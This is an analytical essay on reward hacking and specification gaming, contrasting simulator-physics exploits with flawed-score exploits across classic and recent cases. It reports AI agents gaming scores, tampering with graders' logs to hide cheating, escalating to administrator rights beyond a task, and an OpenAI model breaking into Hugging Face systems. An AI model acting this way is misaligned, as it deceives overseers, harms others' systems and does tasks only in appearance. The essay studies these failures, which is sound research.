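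In an unfinished draft entry, Yudkowsky calls a superintelligence "cognitively uncontainable" if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. He proposes that any superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a machine that can only report whether statements are provable in standard set theory.

An option can exist without an agent being able to reach it. Yudkowsky (2015) describes a novice playing against a powerful chess program who can't foresee its moves but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The program runs on a real computer in a real room, but its search covers only legal moves. A related entry, *strong uncontainability*, includes a similar concession that people can contain any agent in formal tic-tac-toe if it has no real opponent to manipulate.

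The richness of a domain therefore depends on the actions an agent can take as well as its surroundings. This supports the artifact reading for narrow systems such as a chess program or a walking controller, but much less for an agent with a web browser, a command line and an email account. *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even an agent less competent than people can surprise them by searching parts of a domain that they handle badly, and it suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI fit this pattern.

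Researchers could study some of this in simulation. Kovarik and colleagues suggest adding powerful actions or dynamics to an environment without telling the agent's designer. Such an experiment could measure how readily an agent finds options that its designer did not foresee, but not how many such options the real world offers.

### When the agent trains on the real system

DeepMind's collection of examples includes an exploit from the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in which a simulated cheetah turned cartwheels instead of learning to run. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats simulator exploits as a "canary in the coal mine" for learning systems in the real world. But Lambert expects the danger to differ greatly between robots and software.

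Lambert is thankful for the reality gap in robotics because it blocks some of the worst exploits. Physical motion is also orders of magnitude slower than electronics, which slows trial and feedback. Accounting, banking and scheduling, however, already happen inside computers. An agent can learn there on the same software it will later act on, which Lambert calls "sim=real". Feedback arrives as fast as the server responds, and an exploit doesn't have to keep working in a different environment.

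Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a later essay by Lambert about a reasoning model, supports the artifact reading of the old cases, attributing them to brittle environments and unrealistic tasks. It also describes two later forms of the same problem. Training on human feedback could reduce a language model to repetitive gibberish, which Lambert blames on poor reward functions. Training on tasks with checkable answers made models more effective but also stranger, and some learned to hack their scores. A faulty physics engine cannot explain either form, which suggests that the common cause is strong optimization against an imperfect target, though this doesn't show which real systems are exploitable.

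*Grounded Scaling* (2026) also criticises simulators, arguing that they inherit their designers' limited picture of what exists, along with unreliable checks and fragile rewards. It argues that suitable real environments avoid these problems, and therefore favours deterministic real environments for AI agents. This would answer many complaints about artifacts, but it would also remove the protection that Lambert values in robotics, because any exploit an agent learns while training on a real system already works on that system. Deterministic systems also lack the noise that makes delicate exploits fail.

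### The sceptics

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss game-playing agents without claiming that such cases are irrelevant, and they call for research on designs less prone to specification gaming. Their main objection is that an agent that games its specification would fail early tests and never be given a consequential job.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples weakens this objection. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on the doctor's own diagnosis. They use the case to explain why safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly. It also shows that a system can pass its tests by using a shortcut and then be used on real patients.

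Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is more dismissive, though of instrumental convergence rather than exploits. Instrumental convergence is the theory that agents with very different goals will all tend to resist shutdown, because none of them can achieve its goal once it is off. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports that LeCun said in 2019 that fears of this "would only be relevant in a fantasy world". His 2023 prediction of "huge pressures to get rid of unaligned AI systems from customers and regulators" applies more easily to exploits. Transformer itself calls cases like the boat race annoying but manageable, since companies can catch the behaviour and patch it.

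Dharna and colleagues argue that retraining a model after each new exploit cannot reliably stop it from using weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a wider set of defences. They say defenders can examine a system's internals, use AI to find their own flaws first, and place several barriers between an agent and serious harm.

Many of these defences require someone to notice. During a test, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which reported the attack on 16 July 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI seems to have learned of its model's role several days later. Sceptics can point out that the test was unusual; OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

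Legal penalties have a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation with helping to make self-driving cars safer, and note that the car company Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. But they say regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is much harder to trace a harm to a particular product. An exploit that spreads small losses over many people may be closer to the social media case.

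The table lists the main differences between simulators and the real world, a reply to each, and the evidence that could decide the matter.

| Difference in the real world | Reply | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Resets:** a failed attempt can break the robot or lock the account | An agent that plans ahead may need only a few attempts | Counts of the attempts agents make before an exploit works in real software |
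| **Cost:** trials take time and money | Digital trials can be nearly as fast and cheap as simulated ones (Interconnects) | Cost per successful exploit, compared between software and physical systems |
| **Defenders:** people notice and respond | They may notice late or not know which system is responsible | Incident reports that record who noticed, when, and what stopped the agent |
| **Noise:** conditions never repeat exactly | Much software is deterministic, and some exploits work over a wide range of conditions | Transfer tests and hardware experiments that vary the conditions |
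| **Legal sanction:** the law punishes harmful exploits | Penalties fall on companies, and only when someone can trace the harm | Field studies of automated systems before and after enforcement |

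## Exploiting how the environment works and exploiting how the outcome is measured

The walker that slid on its side and the CoastRunners boat that circled in a lagoon both scored well without doing what their designers wanted. The walker could do this only because its simulator was faulty, whereas the boat needed only a badly chosen score. This difference affects how much we can learn from each case about real systems.

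### The two kinds of exploit

Suppose that the designer of a task assumes the environment changes from state to state according to a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The actual function is $T'$. The designer cares about $U(s)$, the value of being in state $s$, but the agent's score is $m(s)$, a measure of that value. (Earlier, $m$ stood for the designer's model. From here on it stands for the measure.)

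Let $J(\pi; T, U)$ be the average total of $U$ that a policy $\pi$ collects in a world that follows $T$, and likewise for the other combinations. Two differences then matter:

$$\text{dynamics gap} = J(\pi; T', m) - J(\pi; T, m)$$

$$\text{measurement gap} = J(\pi; T', m) - J(\pi; T', U)$$

In a dynamics exploit, the policy scores well only because $T'$ differs from $T$, so the dynamics gap is large. In a measurement exploit, the policy reaches states where $m$ is high and $U$ is low, so the measurement gap is large.

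Sims's twitching swimmers are a dynamics exploit. Suppose one covers 10 metres in the simulator but would cover only 1 metre in real water. The dynamics gap is 9 metres. If Sims wanted distance and scored distance, the measurement gap is zero, because the creature does travel 10 metres in the simulator. Now suppose the boat earns 120 points by circling. The dynamics gap is zero because the game runs as its makers programmed it. But circling is worth nothing to someone who wants the boat to finish the race, so the measurement gap is the full 120 points.

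The reality gap between $T$ and $T'$ can also hurt an agent that isn't exploiting anything. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid world in which an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the researchers then move the bridge by one cell. An agent that repeats its old route falls into the lava.

### The boat, the brick and the camera

CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The boat got a high score by going in circles, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

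Leike and colleagues rebuilt the problem as a small circular track with arrow tiles. Moving clockwise onto an arrow tile earns 3 points, and every step subtracts 1. An agent that steps on and off the same tile for 100 steps enters it 50 times and finishes with $50 \times 3 - 100 = 50$ points, the same score it would get by going around the track.

They relate the fault to a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for partial progress. One safe method is to give every position a number $\Phi(s)$ and reward the agent by the change, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, on each move. If stepping onto a tile gives a reward of 3, stepping back off it gives −3. The rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. A full lap is also a closed loop, however, so the designer would have to reward finished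 laps separately.

Shaping also caused trouble in a task where a simulated robot arm had to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm almost never completed a stack by chance, so the researchers added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov and colleagues, 2017) reports that one version calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised the bottom face without picking the brick up. In another failure, the agent grasped the brick but never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

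The third well-known case involved a human judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person repeatedly chooses the better of two short video clips. A program fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent trains on it. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

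None of these three exploits relied on errors in the simulated physics, since a real boat can go in circles, a real brick can lie upside down, and a real hand can block a camera.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies camera-angle tricks, rewritten software tests and tampered logs as "environment level" exploits, because the agent alters the channel through which people observe it. By the definitions above, these are measurement exploits.

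### Which exploits carry over

When researchers move a policy from a simulator to a robot, real physics replaces $T'$, but they usually keep the same scoring rule. The swimmer loses its free energy, but the arm that flips bricks still gets its reward if the rule uses the wrong point on the brick, since real bricks flip over too. In early experiments, Popov and colleagues generally found that performance and learning speed in their simulation matched those on the physical robot well, although they did not test the flip.

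The measure can even get worse when a task moves from simulation to the real world. A simulator provides the exact position of each brick, but Popov and colleagues note that a real workspace may need extra equipment to measure it. Any error in that equipment can also make $m$ differ from $U$.

A dynamics exploit therefore carries over only if the real system has a matching flaw, whereas a measurement exploit needs only an imperfect measure, which nearly every real task has. Leike and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to write an error-free reward function for any reasonably complex real task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to scores compressing many qualities into one number, so that a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same mark. The case for dismissing an exploit as a simulator artifact is therefore much stronger for the twitching swimmers than for the boat, even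 though both cases happened inside a computer.

Agents cannot always exploit an imperfect measure, though. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), researchers told AI agents to look for ways to pass the automatic checks on 1,860 computing tasks without doing the work. After more than 40,000 trials and a second round on the most promising candidates, they confirmed that agents could cheat on 331 tasks, or about 18%. The rest may have flaws that the agents missed. Because the agents were told to cheat, the figure does not show how often they would try it unprompted.

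*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers some evidence that measurement exploits are also easier to use. It planted loopholes in test environments and compared how often models won with and without them. Models that read a hidden solution file reliably won more often. Logical bugs in the environment had mixed effects, and models often couldn't use them to win. A logical bug is close to a dynamics exploit, because the model has to work out what the altered rules allow. Reading the solution file works because the score records only whether the model won. But a file containing the answer is about the easiest loophole to exploit, so the comparison favours measurement exploits.

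Differences like these make a single rate of reward hacking hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, warns against pooling separate mechanisms, such as exploiting visible test cases and manipulating the software a test runs in. It also recommends that researchers report whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole.

### The update time

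Some cases fit both definitions. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident describes one from the training of its models. An agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on a local machine. The task required the post's update time to show a particular date and hour after saving, but the interface had no function for setting the time. The agent explored the machine widely, gained administrator rights, changed the time and received a positive reward.

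Let $m$ be 1 if the post shows the required time and 0 otherwise. The designers presumably assumed a machine on which the agent could not gain those rights. The same behaviour would have failed on such a machine, so the dynamics gap is $1 - 0 = 1$.

The measurement gap depends on what the designers wanted. If they cared only about the time on the post, the agent did what they asked, so $U$ is also 1 and the gap is zero. If they also wanted the agent to stay within its permissions, $U$ is 0 and the gap is 1. Nobody had stated that limit, and the score did not record how the agent changed the time.

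OpenAI treats the case as related to reward hacking. A second case from the same report is a clearer example of reward hacking. An agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a weakness in the setup, got access to the original and copied it into its answer. This agent also needed an unexpected weakness in the environment, but there is much less doubt about $U$, because the task was meant to make the agent write the library itself.

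OpenAI admits that the boundary is hard to draw during training, because people often want a capable agent to find shortcuts. The designers of the update-time task could have fixed it by removing the route to administrator rights, subtracting points for using it, or adding a way to set the time. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks but trains at too large a scale to ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

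This training task was badly made, as a defender of the artifact reading can fairly point out, but its flaw was in the permissions on a working computer, not in simulated physics. Deployed computers can have flaws of that kind too. OpenAI also found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of a training run for the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity.

### Reward tampering

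An agent can also raise its score by changing how the score is measured. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering. It writes the reward as $R(S_t; \theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\theta_t$ is the current settings of the reward function. The designer intends the settings to be $\theta_*$. If the agent's actions can affect $\theta$, it may gain more reward by changing the settings than by improving the state.

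In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants to give 1 point for each diamond and subtract 1 for each rock, but the agent can switch the signs of these rewards by walking onto certain tiles. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes makes rocks and diamonds both worth plus 1, then pushes all of them into the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues also cover tampering with the information that the reward function receives. They imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Leike and colleagues had already built a simple version in which an agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, every plant looks watered. The environment's hypothetical designer did not plan for the bucket, so this is a dynamics exploit as well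 as a measurement exploit.

This definition leaves out much of what people call reward hacking. The boat did not tamper with anything, because the game's scoring stayed the same. That scoring gave too many points for circling. The flipped brick is similar. The hand in front of the camera arguably counts as tampering, since it changed how the picture related to the object. To identify tampering, someone has to say which part of the environment is the reward function and how much influence over it is acceptable.

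One remedy is to have the agent judge its future plans by the reward function it has now. An agent that currently loses points for rocks would gain nothing from a plan to make rocks valuable later. But it may resist legitimate corrections to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an agent has no incentive to change or protect the function if it also plans as though the current function would guide its later choices. They note that this still leaves the problem of writing a good reward function, so the remedy would not have stopped the boat.

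Everitt and colleagues thought that agents at the time were mostly incapable of serious tampering. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that the graders or monitors ultimately received.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the older test worlds to text and tested four language models on them without extra training. On the tomato task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points for plants that looked watered and 3.41 for plants that were actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures.

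Their boat race results are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells, which Çağatan and Zhao classify as reward hacking. But it earned only 9.43 points of visible reward, while a model that completed laps earned 24.07, so this may simply have been poor play. The instructions also left out the goal. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so part of its failure came from not knowing the task. In a separate experiment, training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between their visible and hidden scores.

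### Hackable pairs of rewards

The definition by Skalse and colleagues covers measurement exploits in general, whether or not the agent tampers with anything. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the total of one and lowers the total of the other. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot chooses a fixed set of rooms.

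Random choices remove this safety. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. On average, the owner gets 1.5 points and the robot 0.5. If it cleans only the attic, each gets 1, so the robot prefers the option that is worse for the owner. Once random policies are allowed, the only unhackable pairs are those in which one reward is constant or both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

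This result supports the claim that nearly every real task has an imperfect measure, but it doesn't cover exploits of the simulator's dynamics. If Sims both wanted and rewarded distance traveled in the simulator, the intended and specified rewards are identical and therefore unhackable, even if the physics engine fails to conserve energy.

One pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if no learning process would ever find that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who deliberately built flawed rewards for several environments and trained agents on them. The agents hacked the reward in five of the nine settings.

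## Tests of whether simulator exploits survive outside the simulator

According to physics, Sims's twitching swimmers should fail in real water, but they existed only in a computer, so he never had to test this. Roboticists can test such predictions by training a controller in a simulator, loading it onto a real robot and comparing the two behaviours. An exploit that depends on the simulator's errors should stop working on the robot, so these experiments are the most direct test of the artifact reading.

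### Too little noise and too much

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey reported an early experiment of this kind in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, built a simulation from the measurements, and evolved small neural networks in it for two tasks, driving around an arena without hitting anything and heading for a desk lamp.

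Real sensors and motors are noisy, meaning their readings and speeds vary randomly. Jakobi and colleagues ran the simulation without noise, with the amount they had measured, and with twice that amount. They did five evolutionary runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and seeking light, making 30 runs in all. Then they loaded the evolved networks onto the robot and judged, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. With the measured amount of noise, the average match was 8.0 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for seeking light. Without noise, the averages were 6.2 and 5.6, and with double noise they were 6.8 and 5.4.

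These scores are subjective, and each average covers only five runs. Two individual failures are better evidence because the researchers could explain them.

One network, evolved in a simulation without noise, got around the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. Identical situations produced identical turns there, so the simulated robot could circle the room forever. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, so it could not settle into the circuit, and it ran into things because the network was blind on one side.

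The other network evolved with double noise and found the lamp almost perfectly in simulation. It used two light sensors, each of which controlled the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive the wheels, but the exaggerated noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold and moved the robot forward. In the real world the noise was weaker, and the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

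Both networks depended on an error in the simulator and failed on the robot, as the artifact reading predicts. The second network exploited the extra noise itself, so adding noise indiscriminately to prevent exploits can create new ones. The other networks mostly transferred well, but Jakobi and colleagues point out that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than many other robots.

A simulator can be accurate for some behaviours and badly wrong for others. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a method that uses this. A "transferability function" takes a description of a candidate behaviour and estimates how well the simulator matches reality for it, so the optimizer can account for the simulator's limits. Such a function could give the fast twitching of Sims's creatures a low estimate after a few tests in water, and the search could then turn to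 slower strokes.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) proves that optimizers tend to settle on solutions that a simulator scores incorrectly, even if its errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it.

Suppose that a simulator has uncertain settings, such as the weight of a part or the friction in a joint. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy $\pi$ over all plausible settings, and let $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ be its average over $n$ settings drawn at random. For a policy chosen in advance, $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ is correct on average. But the optimizer chooses whichever policy has the highest $\hat{J}_n$, and for that policy

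$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat{J}_n(\pi)\right] \ge \max_\pi J(\pi).$$

In any sample of settings, the winner's estimated return is at least as high as the truly best policy's, or it would not have won. Averaged over many samples, the best policy's estimate equals its true return, so the winner's estimate must average at least as much as any policy's true return. Muratore and colleagues call the difference between the winner's average estimate and the best policy's true return the simulation optimization bias.

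The bias can be large. If 100 policies are equally good and the simulator misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring policy will look about 2.5 better than it is, on average. With 10 policies the bias is about 1.5, and with a million it is nearly 5.

In practice, policies differ in quality too. If their true returns also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 policies will appear about 3.5 better than average, and half of that lead will be real. So training in an imperfect simulator can really improve a policy while also inflating its score.

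None of these examples involves an exploit. Simulator-bug exploits appear when a few of the simulator's errors are far larger than the rest, like the energy leak that the twitching swimmers used. If one policy in a million benefits from such an error, a search through many millions will probably select that policy.

### Training in many simulators at once

One common defence is domain randomization, which means training a policy across many versions of a simulator that differ in properties such as weight, friction and delay. If the errors in a policy's score were independent across versions, averaging over 25 versions would cut the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.2. The highest-scoring of the 100 equally good policies would then be overrated by only 0.5.

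Randomization also penalizes exploits that need a particular setting. Suppose a policy without the exploit earns 10 points in every version of the simulator, while the exploit earns 100 points in the 5% of versions with the friction it needs and loses 20 in the others. On average the exploit earns $0.05 \times 100 - 0.95 \times 20 = -14$ points, so the optimizer selects the policy without it. But if the exploit earned 1,000 points when it worked, its average would be 31 and it would be selected. Averaging therefore works best when the score has an upper limit.

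Muratore and colleagues tested simulator-trained policies on two real devices, a motorized plate that tilts to bring a ball to its centre and a cart that moves along a rail to keep a pole upright. They trained some policies in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values and others in randomized simulators. Each policy had 40 trials on the real plate and 10 on the real cart. The single-simulator policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed in all but 2 trials with the plate and in every trial with the cart. The policies trained with randomization worked on the real devices in most cases.

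Not every failure here was an exploit. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the single-simulator policy may have failed on the plate because the real friction differed from the simulated value. A policy can be fitted too closely to one friction value without gaining an unrealistic advantage from it.

Randomization can only vary what the simulator represents. All the policies lost more performance on the cart than on the plate, and Muratore and colleagues blame effects missing from their simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. They also developed a rule for when to stop training, based on an estimate of how much performance a policy would lose in a different version of the simulator. The estimate assumes that the real device falls within the range of simulated versions, which they say nobody can guarantee.

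Varying a simulator's physics also doesn't remove errors that every version shares. Sims could have varied the weight of his creatures' limbs and the drag of the water, but as long as every version used the Euler method with the same time step, creatures that twitched fast enough would still have gained energy. Varying the physics doesn't correct a bad scoring rule either, such as the one that rewarded the robot arm for flipping the Lego brick.

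### Learned simulators

A learned model of an environment has a different weakness: it is less reliable in situations unlike its training data, and a policy tends to reach such situations as it improves.

The Doom experiment in *World Models* (2018) is an early example with good measurements. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a model of the game on 10,000 recordings of an agent that moved at random. A second agent then learned to dodge fireballs entirely inside the model. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. A setting called the temperature controlled how randomly the model chose among possible next events. For each temperature, they trained an agent in the model and tested it in the real game.

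| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the game, so the two agents with almost perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent trained at that temperature hardly needed to exploit anything, because it faced no danger. At higher temperatures, fireballs appeared and moved less predictably than in the real game. This made it harder for the agent to find moves that exploited the model's errors, such as putting out fireballs. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the game than in the model.

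Ha and Schmidhuber give another reason their agent could exploit the model. Its controller received the model's internal state as an input, which is roughly like letting a player read the game's memory. Many physics simulators give a controller far less access.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards to errors like these, comparing two transition functions, $T$ and $T'$, under one reward. The pair is exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

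$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

This means that one of two policies is better in the model and the other is better in the world. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that change with time, this happens for every pair of transition functions unless both rank all policies in the same order or one makes all policies equally good. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies makes it possible to find useful unhackable rewards, but the paper shows that it does not guarantee useful unhackable transition functions.

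As with hackable rewards, training may never find such a pair of policies. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan in the model before a looser version of the problem can arise. Long plans are riskier because errors accumulate. If a model goes wrong in 1% of steps, a 10-step plan has a 90% chance of containing no errors, but a 200-step plan has a 13% chance.

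Results from *Dream-MPC* (2026) fit this. Its agent plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. In a simulated task where a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright, the model's predicted returns were close to the agent's actual returns across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper concludes that the policy may not be exploiting the model, probably because the planning horizon is short.

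### Robots trained on imagined video

Many recent robotics projects use a video model as the simulator. Given the robot's actions, the model generates the images that the robot's camera would record. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the generated video shows a successful grasp but the same attempt fails in reality. If training counts the generated grasp as a success, it reinforces the movements that failed.

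They identify two causes. First, the model generates each stretch of video from its own earlier output, so small errors grow. Second, as the policy changes, it chooses actions unlike those in the model's training data. To address both, they start many imagined attempts close to the critical moment, such as just before a grasp, and update the model partway through training with new recordings of the improved policy.

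*DreamTrue* (2026) measures how much such models overestimate success. It compares their predicted success rates for four robot policies with the rates in a conventional robot simulator, using three two-handed tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. A straight-line fit to the baseline model's predictions gives a success rate of 8.7% for a policy that never succeeds. The baseline's predictions were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for the paper's own model. The comparison doesn't measure the conventional simulator's own errors.

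Part of the optimism comes from the training data. Robot demonstrations mostly show successes, as *VLAW* (2026) points out, so a model trained on them has few examples of dropped objects and little basis for predicting a drop. *VLAW* adds recordings of the policy's own attempts on a real robot, including failures. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead estimates how reliable each imagined attempt is and gives the unreliable ones less weight in training. It relies on hand-chosen warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, which may miss some kinds of error.

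Policies can still improve in a flawed model. Jiang and colleagues' method raised a policy's success rate on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, from 40.5% to 69.5%. With the same budget of recorded attempts, an earlier method that used its video model as an ordinary simulator, without the precautions in Jiang and colleagues' method, reached 50.9%, but its success rate on the longest tasks stayed at 13.8%. Jiang and colleagues also report gains on several real robots.

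*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent test on hardware. The task was for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. The researchers trained a video model on 16.5 hours of unstructured activity by the real robot, then trained a policy inside the model. In one exploit, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

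Amigo and colleagues then deliberately ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what really happens when a hand makes those movements, and used the recordings to correct the model. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data. In the corrected model, the box no longer moved by itself, and a policy trained there lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. Policies trained entirely inside a smaller, less accurate model failed all ten attempts on this task and on two others.

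Another exploit in the same study had more to do with the reward than with physics. A four-legged robot was supposed to push a cube into a goal, and it earned a larger reward for reaching the goal than for intermediate progress. With short training episodes, one of the comparison algorithms learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting the smaller reward. A real robot can make the same movements, so correcting the video model would probably not have removed this exploit. After the researchers lengthened the episodes, the retrained policy got the cube into the goal in 4 of 10 real trials.

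### What a failed transfer shows

When a policy's trick works in a simulator but fails on the robot, that trick is an artifact of the simulator. For example, a box that jumps into a hand is an error in a video model, and real boxes don't do this. There is good evidence for this from both hand-written and learned simulators.

However, researchers' terminology makes the record look more one-sided than it is. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes a way to repair learned models, defines model exploitation as finding errors that yield high returns which "do not transfer to the true environment". By that definition, no case of model exploitation can survive outside the model. If a policy found a surprising trick in simulation that also worked on a real robot, its designers would probably report it as a good result or as a badly chosen reward.

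An exploit that fails to transfer can still cause harm. Muratore and colleagues warn that a policy that relies on a simulator's errors can damage the robot that runs it. The jittering Khepera backed into a wall, and a heavier machine could do more damage. This risk comes from malfunction, so it does not support the idea that agents will find and use flaws in real systems.

Transfer tests provide little evidence about whether an optimizer could find flaws in a real system, because the optimizer in these tests searches only the simulator. An attack built on a flaw in one bank's software will usually fail at another bank, but the second bank's software may have different flaws.

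A simulator and the real system sometimes share a flaw. If the Q\*bert bug belongs to the game, the emulator reproduced it and the exploit would also work on an original console. A learned model could also reproduce bugs if they appeared in the software recordings it trained on. The more accurate the simulator, the more of the real system's flaws an agent could find in it.

To learn whether the target has flaws an optimizer can use, researchers have to run the optimizer on the target itself, as they have done with some physical devices.

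## Experiments on physical hardware and sensors

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design electronic circuits. He tested each candidate on a real chip rather than in a simulator, so no result could come from faulty simulated physics. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that worked perfectly by means that the rules of digital design forbid.

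### Thompson's tone detector

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits specified everything in it. The circuit had to distinguish a square wave of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson supplied no clock or outside components, and many people thought the task impossible. A signal passed through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, and one cycle of the slower wave lasts about 200,000 times longer than that.

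The algorithm started with 50 random strings of bits and ran for 5,000 generations. Each test took five seconds, so the experiment lasted two to three weeks. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones, but small effects in the measuring equipment gave some credit to circuits that just connected the input to the output. The search could not get past these useless circuits until Thompson corrected the scoring formula.

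By generation 2,550 the best circuit was producing waveforms that would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100 its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors, and it normally switches fully on or off. Designers can safely treat voltages as ones and zeros because they follow rules, such as keeping all the cells in step with a clock. The algorithm had no such rules, so it could also use the voltages in between. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values one after another, undoing the change whenever performance dropped. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them badly worsened the circuit's performance. He suggests that they affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or by electromagnetic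 coupling.

In the earlier notation, $T$ is the chip as its logic diagram describes it and $T'$ is the actual silicon. The circuit should fail under $T$ but works under $T'$, so the dynamics gap is large. The measurement gap is zero because Thompson got the tone detector he wanted. The case is therefore closer to Krenn's ten-dimensional quantum state than to cheating, though the algorithm would just as readily have kept an unwanted trick that scored well.

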